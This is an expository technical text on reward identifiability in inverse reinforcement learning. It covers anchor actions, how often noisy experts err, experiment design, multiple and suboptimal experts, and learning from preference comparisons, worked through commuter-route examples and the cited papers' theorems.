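In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) show that, in a two-period model, such data determine the remaining utilities only once the analyst has fixed the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future preferences for one reference option. If the analyst fixes these differently, other utilities fit the same data equally well.

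If the choice does not affect the future, assuming a discount factor and a shock distribution is enough to recover the differences in utility between options from the data. Otherwise, these two assumptions determine only the difference in value between two plans. One plan takes option i today and the reference option tomorrow, the other takes the reference option on both days, and both continue optimally. The data thus show what a plan is worth but not how much of that value comes today. Magnac and Thesmar cite Manski's proof that a chooser who ignores the future can imitate any forward-looking one, which is the case v = 0 again.

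### Ways to settle on one reward

Econometricians address this ambiguity by specifying the reward of one *anchor action* in each state. Kang's example is Rust's study of bus maintenance, where the anchor is replacing the engine and the analyst supplies the cost of a new one.

Kang goes through the calculation in steps. Suppose the anchor is worth 0. The log-ratios give the value of every other action relative to it. The value of each state then satisfies

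$$V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S')\mid s,\text{anchor}]-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi(\text{anchor}\mid s),$$

which has exactly one solution because of the discount. Subtracting the discounted future value from the value of each action leaves its reward.

The result depends on the anchor. Take a maximum-entropy expert who moves freely among the three places with γ = 0.9 and gets 1, 0.9 or 0 for the place it goes to. Two different anchors give these rewards:

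| Step | If going to A is worth 0 | If staying put is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in B | −0.1 | 0 |
| Stay in C | −1 | 0 |
| A to B | −0.1 | −1 |
| A to C | −1 | −10 |
| B to A | 0 | 1 |
| C to A | 0 | 10 |

If we assume that going to A is worth 0, the learner recovers the true reward minus 1, and A is the best place to be. If we instead assume that staying put is worth 0, all three places look equally good to stay in, and the preference for A appears as penalties and rewards for travel. Both columns produce the same behaviour at every β. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it excludes no behaviour. But someone who had to assign the expert to one place permanently would choose A using one column and have no basis for choosing using the other.

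Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the reward with the smallest average square, weighting each step by how often the expert takes it. There is always exactly one such reward. For the three places, the expert receives about half of a place's worth on arrival and about half on departure, with worth measured from the average. Nothing in the expert's behaviour supports that split. Belomestny and colleagues say that they select one representative from the rewards that fit and do not remove the ambiguity.

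Requiring the reward to depend only on the current place often works. If people can move freely, it determines the reward up to an added constant. It fails when people have to alternate between two groups of places, such as several homes at night and several workplaces by day. As Cao and colleagues show for environments with such a cycle, the learner can add c to the reward of every home and subtract c/γ from the reward of every workplace without changing any choice.

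A deadline can distinguish the rewards in the table without any arbitrary choice. Cao and colleagues prove that a learner can determine the reward up to a constant if it stays the same over time, the learner knows the reward at the end, and the expert's possible paths are varied enough. With three places and free movement, a two-step task is enough. On the last move, the expert has no later moves to consider, so the odds of each choice depend only on immediate rewards. Under the travel costs, going from A to C on the last move is 10 worse than staying. One move earlier, it is only about 1 worse, because the expert can still collect 10 on the way back. Under the true reward, it is 1 worse both times. If the expert's odds don't change as the deadline approaches, the expert therefore does not have those travel costs. Cao and colleagues also prove that a second environment can resolve the ambiguity.

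### When the expert is nearly perfect

All these results assume unlimited data. How much data a learner needs in practice depends on β. For the three routes under reward 1, the odds of B against A are e^(−0.1β):

| β | Odds of B against A | The expert takes B about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0067 | 149 choices |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 22,000 choices |
| 200 | 0.000000002 | 485 million choices |

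A commuter with β = 100 takes B about once in sixty years of daily trips, and one with β = 200 takes it less than once in a million years. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues holds at every finite β, but the mistakes it relies on disappear as the expert approaches perfection.

When a mistake occurs, it is very informative. At β = 50, a single trip to B is about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as probable under reward 1 as under reward 2, where B is worth 0. One such trip is enough to rank B above C under the model. If the hundred mornings in the original example came from this expert, there was roughly an even chance of seeing at least one trip to B.

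The value of C is much harder to measure from this expert, who takes C about once in 5 × 10²¹ choices. In general, the best expert for measuring a difference in value is one who chooses the worse option fairly often. With a known β and a fixed number of mornings, the estimate of the gap between A and B is most precise at β ≈ 24, when the expert takes B about once in twelve mornings. The gap between A and C is ten times as large, and the best β for measuring it is about 2.4, so no single commuter is ideal for both.

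Published error bounds can be small even when this problem remains. Belomestny and colleagues bound the error of their estimated reward for a given number of observations, and the bound shrinks as the expert becomes less random. They weight the error on each action by how often the expert takes it, and their lower limit on an action's probability falls exponentially as the expert becomes less random. At β = 200, a learner that swaps the values of B and C has a weighted average squared error of less than two billionths, but still takes the wrong route when the bridge closes.

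The rarer the mistakes, the more the inferred gap also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. If the shocks were normally distributed with the same spread, a trip to B once in 485 million choices would imply a gap of about 0.05 instead of 0.1.

### Two uses of entropy

Researchers use entropy for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to claim that experts err with exponential probabilities. If they do, each trip to B is evidence about B.

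The other is to break ties that the evidence can't settle by preferring whatever assumes the least. Ramachandran and Amir do this when they choose a prior. Without other information, they assume that the rewards of all states are independent and identically distributed, and they justify this by maximum entropy. After a hundred mornings on A, such a learner still considers B and C equally good because its prior treated them alike.

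Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, when the expert is optimal and its whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's selection rule is equivalent to picking the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards near zero. Using the rule therefore amounts to assuming, before seeing the expert's behaviour, that rewards near zero are more plausible.

The maximum-entropy formula can serve either purpose, which makes its output hard to interpret. If someone fits it to the record of an optimal expert who always takes A, the gap between B and C is an accident of training, as with behaviour cloning. The program still reports numbers for B and C, and they look just like numbers that real mistakes would have produced.

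### Estimating the expert's skill

The calculations so far treat β as known. If β is unknown, the learner faces a further ambiguity, because only the product of β and the reward affects the choices. An expert with the reward (1, 0.9, 0) and β = 50 behaves exactly like one with (0.5, 0.45, 0) and β = 100. Similarly, a commuter who often strays from the best route may be careless or may have only a weak preference among the routes.

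Carreno-Medrano and colleagues estimate skill and reward together. They define expertise as the ability to choose the actions that best serve one's own objective, so a skilled person with odd preferences still counts as an expert. The reward is a weighted sum of known features of the task, and the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with an unknown temperature (1/β). The robot starts by treating all combinations of weights and temperature as equally probable, then updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each demonstration. One variant considers only a finite list of combinations, which is fast but gives wrong estimates if none of them is close to the person's own. The other searches the whole range for the combination that fits best.

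In simulations, they report error measures about a hundred times smaller on average than those of a learner with wrong assumptions about the person's preferences and skill. The comparison shows how much a wrong assumption can increase the error, but not that demonstrations can separate skill from strength of preference. Doubling both the weights and the temperature leaves the policy unchanged, so only the limits on the weights, or the choice of list, can rule out one of the two descriptions. This ambiguity does not affect the relative sizes of the weights, which are what a robot needs to choose between routes.

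Relative skill is also easier to estimate than absolute skill. If two commuters have the same reward and the first commuter's log-odds are twice the second's, the first commuter's β is also twice as large. To estimate β for one commuter alone, the learner needs something of known value to fix the scale, such as a toll on the bridge. Dividing the change the toll causes in the log-odds of A against B by the toll gives β per unit of money.

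## Second view: observe the expert in other situations, or observe other experts

When the bridge closes, the expert has to choose between B and C. If it takes B on even one such morning, then B is at least as good as C, and the learner can discard reward 2. The learner could not have done so after even ten thousand mornings with the bridge open. This method doesn't depend on the expert making mistakes, so it suits nearly perfect experts, whose errors are too rare to learn from.

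An observer who can close any route can learn how the expert ranks all of them. With ten routes, the observer closes the expert's favourite, sees which one the expert takes instead, closes that one too, and continues until the expert chooses between the last two. This takes nine observations and identifies the expert's ranking out of 3,628,800 possible rankings.

A ranking still doesn't show how much better one route is than another, but the observer can learn this by watching the commuter when the bridge is open only some of the time. If A is worth 1, C is worth 0 and the bridge is open with probability p, trying the bridge is worth p on average, because a commuter who finds it closed has to take C. An optimal commuter who knows p therefore tries the bridge when p is above the value of B and takes B when p is below it. The observer can vary p to find where the commuter switches, and p at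 that point equals the value of B.

### Reconstructing the whole reward

Amin and Singh combined these two ideas in an algorithm. It assumes the learner can give actions any effects and then see what the expert would do in every state.

The algorithm starts by finding the best and the worst state. It pairs up the states and, within each pair, lets the expert either stay in its current state or move to the other one, so the expert's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. The pairs don't affect one another, so one environment can test them all, and each experiment eliminates half of the candidates. With 1,024 states, ten experiments are enough to find the best one, and the same procedure finds the worst.

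The algorithm then turns the best and worst states into places that nobody can leave. In every other state s, the expert can stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If it stays, then

$$R(s)\;\ge\;\alpha R_{\min}+(1-\alpha)R_{\max}.$$

Each answer halves the range in which R(s) can lie. Under reward 1, for example, the expert in B would turn down a 50 per cent chance of A, then 75 per cent, then 87.5 per cent, but accept 93.75 per cent. After four experiments, the learner knows that B is worth between 0.875 and 0.9375. Every state has its own α, so the learner can run all the searches at once.

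The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 1,024 states and an error of 0.001, about thirty environments are enough for the learner to recover the reward up to its units. The learner needs about twelve thousand choices across those environments, however, because it takes about a thousand comparisons to find each extreme and ten answers for every other state.

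### When the learner can only move walls

Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but can't make a mouse jump from one corner to another. Moving the walls still lets the psychologist measure preferences, because it changes distances. In their example, square x is worth more than square y, but the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If γ is 0.8, the seven extra steps multiply the value of x by 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, so y must be worth at least 21 per cent of x if no other square on the way gives a reward.

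For a learner with a limited choice of environments, they propose a greedy method. At each step, it picks the environment whose least informative answer would remove the most volume from the feasible set. This works well because of *submodularity*, which means that an experiment never removes more volume after other experiments than it would have removed before them, so the method loses little by taking the largest guaranteed reduction first. If the best possible strategy is guaranteed to remove a certain volume in n experiments, the greedy method comes within ε of that volume after at most n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the starting volume. For V = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4.6n.

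A hundredth of the volume can still contain a great many rankings. For the guarantee to apply to a volume as small as that of a single ranking of a hundred places, ε must be 1/100!, which raises the limit to 364n experiments.

Amin and Singh's simulation is better evidence for the method. In the grid of 100 squares, where a single maze left an error above 5 on the worst square, 25 mazes chosen greedily reduced the average error to 0.27. The better of two methods that drew mazes at random still had an error of 0.97 after 25 mazes, a level the greedy method reached after 16. Five of the squares were worth 1, so an error of 0.97 can make such a square look almost worthless. The greedy method did better even though it chose each maze from only ten drawn at random. These figures are for a learner that saw an optimal agent's policy in every square.

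*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also lets the learner choose the environments, and contrasts this with earlier active methods, which mostly asked the expert for more demonstrations in particular states. Such requests help a learner that is unsure what the expert would do in those states, but they don't help it rank B and C while the bridge is open. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects from a fixed list of possible dynamics. After an optional warm-up, its method uses the current reward estimate to decide where to watch the expert next. In the basic version, each reward update requires solving a reinforcement learning problem for every environment selected so far.

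All these methods need an expert who is competent in every environment. A commuter who has crossed the bridge for ten years may take C on the first morning of the closure because she has never driven B. A learner that treats her as optimal then discards every reward that puts B above C, including the true one, and no later observation can restore it. Amin and Singh's search has the same problem. If the expert in B wrongly accepts the 50 per cent gamble, the search can't return to values above 0.5, and it ends with an error of 0.4 if B is worth 0.9. An observer can wait until the commuter has learned the new routes, but has to know when she has learned them.

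### Two noisy experts

A noisy expert needs to be observed in fewer environments, because the odds of it choosing one action over another already show how much the actions differ in value. Observing one such expert still leaves the value of each state undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove that adding a second noisy expert with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant, if the second expert's discount factor or the effects of its actions differ enough from the first's.

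Observing the expert at a different discount helps distinguish a preference for A from the travel costs that imitate it at γ = 0.9. Under those travel costs, a round trip from A to C costs 10 now and brings in 10 one step later. The later 10 is worth 9 at γ = 0.9 and 5 at γ = 0.5, so the trip loses 1 at the first discount and 5 at the second. If the expert cares about the places themselves, the trip loses 1 at either discount. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the expert would go to A 2.7 times as often as to C if it cares about the places, and 148 times as often if it has the travel costs.

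Whether two experts are enough in general depends on a set of linear equations. Each expert's odds determine the reward once the values of its states are known. Since both experts have the same reward, the two calculations must agree for every state and action. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that is easy to carry out. Two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when

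$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1,$$

where n is the number of states and the tables T contain the transition probabilities for each of the k actions in each expert's environment. The *rank* is the number of independent equations.

With three places and free movement between them, there are nine equations, one for each step, and six unknowns, the value of each place for each of two experts. The rank can't reach six, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so the learner needs a rank of five. If both experts have the same environment and discount, the rank is only three, since the second expert repeats the first. If they share the environment but one has γ = 0.9 and the other γ = 0.5, the rank is five. For three experts and n places, the test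 uses a larger table and requires a rank of 3n − 1.

A shorter test applies when the experts differ only in their discount. The reward is determined if, however we assign numbers to the places without making them all equal, there is a place where the choice of action affects the expected next number. Free movement passes this test because the expert can go straight to a higher or a lower number. The people who alternate between homes and workplaces fail it because, if every home has the number 1 and every workplace 0, the next number is the same whatever they do. Rolland and colleagues point out that the same test decides whether a single expert is enough when the reward doesn't depend on the action.

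Even when two experts pass the test, Cao and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated policies can grow large in the reward if the experts are too similar. For example, if the second expert's discount is 0.89 instead of 0.5, the trip to C and back loses 1.1 instead of 1 under the travel costs. At β = 1, reliably detecting the difference then takes several thousand choices from each expert, compared with a handful at γ = 0.5.

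In simulations, Rolland and colleagues found the required rank in all 100 of their random environments with 18 states and five actions. They also found it in a 100-square grid where the experts' moves went astray at different rates, 0.2 and 0.4. When a learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, a tiny error can change the rank, so they give a safety margin that grows with the estimation error.

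### What no number of experts can show

Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of experts leaves the reward undetermined if the state includes a variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of everything else. For example, a commuter's choice of route doesn't affect whether it rains, so adding 5 to the reward of every route on rainy days changes no commuter's behaviour in any climate.

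A learner can often behave optimally without knowing the true reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward consistent with the experts in two environments leads to optimal behaviour in a third if and only if observing an expert there would not rule out any of those rewards. In a grid with random wind, they found that the learner gained no more information after observing four experts, each with a different wind pattern. The reward it had learned was still wrong, but it produced the optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

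They found the same in a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity changes on its own. Two experts gave a rank of 552, far below the required 799, but were enough to predict the behavior of a third whose productivity varied much more. The learner can also recover this reward exactly if it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment.

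### Decisions under uncertainty

Researchers don't have to build new environments if everyday decisions already have uncertain outcomes. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of an official who decides whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, every official lets the traveller go, so the decision reveals nothing about the official's preferences. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the official weighs individual freedom against public health.

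Let c be the loss from quarantining a healthy traveller and 1 − c the loss from releasing an infected one. If the probability of infection is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) for quarantine and (1 − c)q for release. Quarantine is therefore better when q is at least c. An official who quarantines at 20 per cent but not at 15 per cent has a c between 0.15 and 0.2, so for this official one missed infection is as bad as 4 to 5.7 needless quarantines.

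Laidlaw and Russell's main theorem gives the number of decisions a learner has to see. To estimate c within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where p_c measures how common cases with q close to c are. The estimate can be off by more than ε only if no case falls within ε of c on one of its two sides. Each case falls on a given side with probability at least p_cε, so the chance that m cases all miss it is at most exp(−mp_cε). Doubling this for the two sides and setting it equal to δ gives the formula.

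If all values of q are equally common, p_c is 1, and 369 decisions determine c within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. Amin and Singh's learner would need only seven, because it chooses its gambles instead of waiting for them. If every case is clear, q is always 0 or 1, so p_c is 0 and no number of decisions is enough, even though the official decides correctly every time.

The official may also decide badly in certain ways. Laidlaw and Russell consider an emergency room doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate and makes the best decisions possible with that information. If the learner knows which information the doctor uses, the formula has the same form as before. If the learner must also work this out, the required number of decisions grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the learner needs further assumptions.

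The learner also has to know the probabilities behind the decisions. Suppose the official believes that travellers with certain symptoms have a 40 per cent chance of infection, and sets the threshold for quarantine there. If the learner puts that chance at 20 per cent, it will estimate c at half its true value. The theorem also assumes that people minimise expected cost, though Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people may not decide this way.

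### Experts who are worse by a known amount

Laidlaw and Russell show that even unlimited data does not determine c if we assume only that a suboptimal decision-maker's expected loss is close to the smallest possible. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) shows that this kind of assumption can still rule out many rewards when the learner observes worse experts besides an optimal one. The learner knows an upper limit ξ on how far each worse expert's return falls below the optimal expert's, and needs no assumption about how often people make mistakes of a given size.

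Suppose one commuter is optimal and takes A, and another always takes B and loses at most 0.2. B must then be within 0.2 of A, which rules out reward 2. The remaining rewards fill about a tenth of the cube instead of a third, and B beats C in 82 per cent of them. When the bridge closes, the learner can take B and lose no more than 0.2, because C is no better than A and B is within 0.2 of A.

When there are several steps, the limit applies to the total shortfall, where an action's shortfall is how much worse it is than the optimal action. Poiani and colleagues prove that a reward fits if and only if the optimal expert is optimal under it and the worse expert's discounted shortfalls add up to at most ξ from every starting state. An expert who settles in B repeats the same mistake at every step, so at γ = 0.9 the shortfall of staying in B can be at most ξ/10. Observing the worse expert adds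 no constraint on actions that expert never takes.

The hard part is finding ξ. Poiani and colleagues offer a formula for a worse expert who has the same reward but plans with another discount γ′:

$$\xi=\frac{2\,|\gamma-\gamma'|}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}.$$

With discounts of 0.9 and 0.8, ξ is 10. Rewards between 0 and 1 can't produce a larger difference in return, so the constraint excludes no rewards. In another formula, they derive ξ from how closely the two policies agree. They state that this limit holds for every reward, so it can't rule any out. Useful limits have to come from some other knowledge of the experts, such as what a racing team knows about its drivers.

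Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller feasible set that worse experts give takes at least as many observations as estimating the original one, and can take many more if the worse experts rarely choose some of their actions.

### No optimal expert at all

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, published in May 2026, does not assume an optimal expert. Each demonstrator has a stated limit on its loss, and the learner keeps the rewards under which all of them stay within their limits. If a commuter on B loses at most 0.1, the learner can exclude reward 2 even though nobody has taken A, but nothing in this record shows that A is any good.

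A new demonstrator can shrink the feasible set but never enlarge it. It is sure to shrink the set if it spends enough time on actions that nobody has taken before and its limit is low enough. This condition can be strict. For example, if earlier demonstrators have covered 100 combinations of state and action and a new one spends a tenth of its time on others, its limit has to be below 0.001, on a scale where all rewards add up to 1. The set may still shrink when the condition is not met.

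The paper gives two guarantees that the optimal policy is at least nearly optimal under every remaining reward. The first applies if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. The second applies even if all the demonstrators are poor, but it requires that for every seriously wrong reward there is a demonstrator whose limit excludes it. Having somebody demonstrate each correct choice is not enough. Suppose a trip has two legs with two options each, and two commuters with the same limit each get a different leg right. If the preferences were reversed, each commuter would still get exactly one leg right, so the reversed preferences fit the record equally well.

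The method performed well in a simulated grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that served as shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one portal. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy method hardly improved, going from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treats frequent behaviour as good and most demonstrators ignored any given portal. The comparison used the same fixed inverse temperature and limit for all demonstrators, so other settings could change the difference between the two methods.

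The experimenters also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools correctly. The learned model ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one in 64 per cent of cases with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, worse than chance.

Both experiments require someone to supply the limits. If the commuter on B loses 0.3, a limit of 0.1 excludes the true reward, while a limit of 1 excludes nothing. When the right limits are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the learner's performance on separate data. This check requires some other way to tell good performance from bad.

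## Third view: ask the expert to compare options

The learner can find out how the commuter ranks B and C by asking, without anyone having to close the bridge. The expert doesn't have to carry out either option to compare them, so someone who can't steer a robot arm through a task may still see which of two recorded attempts went better.

### Every answer cuts the feasible set

If the commuter says that B is better than C, then R(B) ≥ R(C). In the cube of candidate rewards, the points where R(B) = R(C) form a plane, and the answer rules out everything on one side of it. The side that remains is a *half-space*. The mornings when the commuter took A had left a third of the cube. The plane divides this third into two mirror images, so one sixth of the cube remains. The answer rules out reward 2 but not reward 1, so the learner takes B when the bridge closes.

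A full ranking of n options leaves 1/n! of the candidates, because each of the n! possible orders takes up the same volume. Knowing only the best option leaves 1/n. With ten options, the full ranking leaves one part in 3,628,800, while the best option alone leaves one part in ten.

Tasks with many steps work the same way. Brown and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features, with weights w. Let Φ_π be the discounted amount of each feature that policy π collects on average. The return of the policy is then w·Φ_π, so π₁ is at least as good as π₂ exactly when

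$$w\cdot(\Phi_{\pi_1}-\Phi_{\pi_2})\ge 0.$$

This is again a half-space, now in the space of weights. Brown and colleagues use it to prove that knowing a total ranking of all policies never leaves more ambiguity, measured by volume, than knowing only the optimal policy does. Knowing the optimal policy gives one inequality for each other policy, since the optimal one must be at least as good. A total ranking contains all these inequalities and adds those between the other policies. Adding inequalities can't increase the volume of the set of weights that satisfy them all.

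But nobody collects a total ranking for a large task, and a few comparisons can rule out fewer rewards than a demonstration does. If the learner knows nothing else, "B is better than C" is consistent with half of the cube, while the mornings on A are consistent with a third.

### Choices from different sets

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe demonstrations and comparisons with a single formula. A person chooses an option c from a set 𝒞 with the exponential probabilities of a noisily optimal expert:

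$$P(c\mid r,\mathcal{C})=\frac{\exp(\beta\,r(c))}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp(\beta\,r(c'))},$$

where r(c) is the return of c. In a demonstration, 𝒞 contains every course of events the person could have produced. In a comparison, it contains only the two on offer. As β grows without limit, the formula turns into the inequalities of an optimal expert, r(c) ≥ r(c′) for every c′ in the set.

The formula also covers behaviour that doesn't look like a choice between courses of events. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a person who switches a robot off. The set has two members, switching the robot off and doing nothing. A second rule, the *grounding function*, maps each member to something with a return. Doing nothing maps to the robot's planned motion, and switching it off maps to the motion so far followed by standing still. The robot can therefore treat being switched off as a comparison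 between these two.

The set of options determines how much a choice can reveal. The mornings on A rule out more than one comparison does because the commuter chooses among three routes instead of two, but those three are the same every morning the bridge is open. A learner that asks questions can change the set each time. Closing roads also changes it, and gives the expert larger sets to choose from. Nine closures were enough to rank ten routes. With yes-or-no questions, the learner may need 22, because ten routes can be ranked in 3,628,800 orders and each answer at best halves the number remaining.

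A learner that misjudges the set of options the expert had draws false conclusions. Suppose roadworks had blocked B all along and the learner didn't know. The mornings on A would show only that A is better than C, so the true reward could be (0.9, 1, 0), but the learner would exclude it. Jeon and colleagues point out that every implicit set carries this risk. Comparisons largely avoid it because the learner specifies the set itself.

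### The Bradley-Terry model

With two options, the formula simplifies to

$$P(B\text{ over }C)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\,[R(B)-R(C)])}.$$

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. To compare longer courses of events, the model uses their returns in place of the two rewards. Most methods that learn from comparisons assume some version of it, though people may not judge courses of events by their returns.

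The commuter with β = 100 takes B about once in sixty years of daily trips under reward 1 and practically never takes C. If the learner asks her to compare B and C, she gives the wrong answer with a probability of about 10⁻³⁹. Her answer is also about 10³⁹ times as probable under reward 1 as under reward 2, so one question is enough to tell apart two rewards that a lifetime of demonstrations would barely distinguish.

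The odds of B against C are e⁹⁰ to 1 in both kinds of data, assuming the commuter answers as carefully as she drives. A demonstration can show these odds only on a morning when she fails to take A, but the question leaves A out. The difference between B and C is so large that she could answer far less carefully and still be reliable. At β = 5, she would choose B 98.9 per cent of the time.

A single answer is weaker evidence if the options are close in value. If C were worth 0.89 instead of 0, the commuter with β = 100 would put B first only 73 per cent of the time. But a learner that got the order wrong would lose only 0.01 when the bridge closed.

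### Order and size

Suppose the expert answers every question perfectly and ranks the routes A, B, C. The rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) both fit this ranking, and repeating the questions won't show which is correct. A noisy expert with β = 5 chooses A over B 62 per cent of the time under the first reward and 98.9 per cent of the time under the second. A learner that knows β can calculate the difference in reward between A and B from this percentage, so noisy answers reveal more than perfect ones.

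Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited comparisons of each kind leave undetermined:

| Answers | What the expert compares | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, β known | Any stretches of events | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy, β known | Complete courses from a starting state | Potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Perfect | Any stretches of events | Rewards for impossible steps and the scale; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the steps and leaves zero at zero |
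| Perfect | Complete courses from a starting state | At least potential shaping with equal starting potentials, the scale, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Perfect | Gambles over complete courses | Exactly potential shaping with equal starting potentials, the scale, and rewards for unreachable steps |

Noisy comparisons between any stretches of events determine the reward of every possible step exactly, with no unknown constant. This works because the learner can ask the expert to compare a single step with an empty stretch, which has no steps and a return of 0. It is less clear whether anyone could answer such a question sensibly.

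Asking the expert to compare complete courses of events can still resolve an ambiguity that its behaviour leaves open. With free movement among three places, a preference for being in A and a suitable set of travel penalties produced the same choices at every β. The learner can ask whether the expert would rather start and stay in A or start and stay in C. If the expert cares about the places, staying in A is worth 10 more at γ = 0.9. If only the travel penalties matter, the two options are worth the same. The expert's actions cannot reveal this difference, because no action lets it choose its starting place.

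If all three places are possible starting points, they must all have the same potential, so shaping can only add a constant to the reward. If the expert always starts in A, the potentials of B and C can still take any value.

Comparisons also show the learner which outcome was good. In an earlier example, an action led to B or C with equal probability, and demonstrations could not distinguish rewards of 2 and 0 from a reward of 1 for each. The expert can compare a course in which the action led to B with one in which it led to C.

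How much perfect answers reveal depends on the environment. If the expert makes a single choice among three routes, they reveal only the order of the routes. If the expert can move freely among three places and the reward depends only on the place, comparisons of longer trajectories also reveal the relative sizes of the rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 in places A, B and C, staying in B forever is worth 9. Spending 21 steps in A and the rest in C is worth 8.91, and one more step in A raises this to 9.02. If the expert prefers staying in B to the first plan but not to the second, the reward in B must be between 0.891 and 0.902, on a scale where A is 1 and C is 0. Because environments differ in this way, Skalse and colleagues give only bounds on what perfect comparisons reveal.

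When outcomes are uncertain, knowing their order isn't enough to choose the best action. If the bridge is open on only half of the days, a perfect ranking of the routes still doesn't show whether to try the bridge or take B. Skalse and colleagues find that almost every other kind of data they study is enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment it comes from.

The learner can get the missing size by asking the expert to choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. An expert who takes B values it above the midpoint between A and C, and one who takes the gamble values B below that midpoint. Questions with other chances of A narrow down B's value, as Amin and Singh's gambles did, but asking a hypothetical question is much easier than setting up a new environment. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a complete set of such preferences determines the returns up to a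 positive scale and a constant, which gives the last row of the table.

Inferring the sizes of reward differences from noisy answers depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Suppose an expert misreads one question in twenty, however far apart the options are. She then chooses A over B, B over C and A over C 95 per cent of the time each. A learner that fits the Bradley-Terry model to these answers places B halfway between A and C, whatever B's true value, and so is indifferent between B and an even gamble on A or C. If A is worth 1, B 0.9 and C 0, taking the gamble instead of B loses 0.4 on average.

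### When a second kind of data helps

Skalse and colleagues call one source of data *no more ambiguous* than another if it can distinguish every pair of rewards that the other can. Two sources are *incomparable* if each distinguishes some pair that the other can't. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone, because the combined data distinguish every pair that either source does.

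In the half-open bridge example, if an optimal commuter takes B, then B must be at least as good as C and as the average of A and C. This leaves five twelfths of the cube, but it doesn't show whether A is better than B, so (0.9, 1, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0) both fit. A perfect ranking of A over B over C leaves one sixth of the cube, and excludes (0.9, 1, 0) but not (1, 0.1, 0). Together, the choice and the ranking leave one twelfth.

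Demonstrations from mornings when the bridge is open would add nothing to this ranking, which already puts A first. Demonstrations also add nothing to noisy comparisons of every possible stretch of events, because those comparisons already determine the reward. Skalse and colleagues observe that most data sources leave similar ambiguities about the reward as long as the environment stays the same, and they expect data from several environments to reveal more. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, though. When the number of answers is limited, a demonstration may still save the learner many questions, even if enough answers would eventually make it redundant.

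### How many questions settle the order

Brown and colleagues calculate that k randomly chosen comparisons leave about 1/2ᵏ of the wrong rewards, so seven are enough to remove 99 per cent. But ten routes can be ranked in about 3.6 million orders, and one per cent of those is still about 36,000.

The remaining errors are harder to remove than this calculation implies. It assumes that a random comparison is equally likely to expose any wrong reward, but a reward that only swaps two neighbours in the order conflicts with just one of the 45 possible comparisons. To be certain of the whole order, the learner must ask about all nine pairs of neighbours, which takes about 41 questions on average if it picks pairs at random without repeats.

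Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) prove limits of this kind in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, for a learner that wants a reward compatible with all of the expert's preferences. Their tasks have a fixed number of steps, H, and the reward can differ from step to step. Suppose each step has N combinations of state and action, and the expert answers perfectly. A learner that fixes all its questions in advance may need H·N(N − 1)/2 of them, because any pair it leaves out could turn out to be neighbours in the expert's ranking. A learner that chooses each question after hearing the previous answer can sort the combinations, but the number of questions still grows at least in proportion to H·N log₂ N.

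They also prove that omitting one necessary question can, in the worst case, cause the largest possible error in the reward. For example, a learner that knows A is best but never asks the expert to compare B and C may infer rewards of (1, 0, 1) when the true rewards are (1, 1, 0). An error this large need not be typical. If a hundred routes had values spread evenly between 0 and 1, confusing two neighbours would produce an error of about 0.01.

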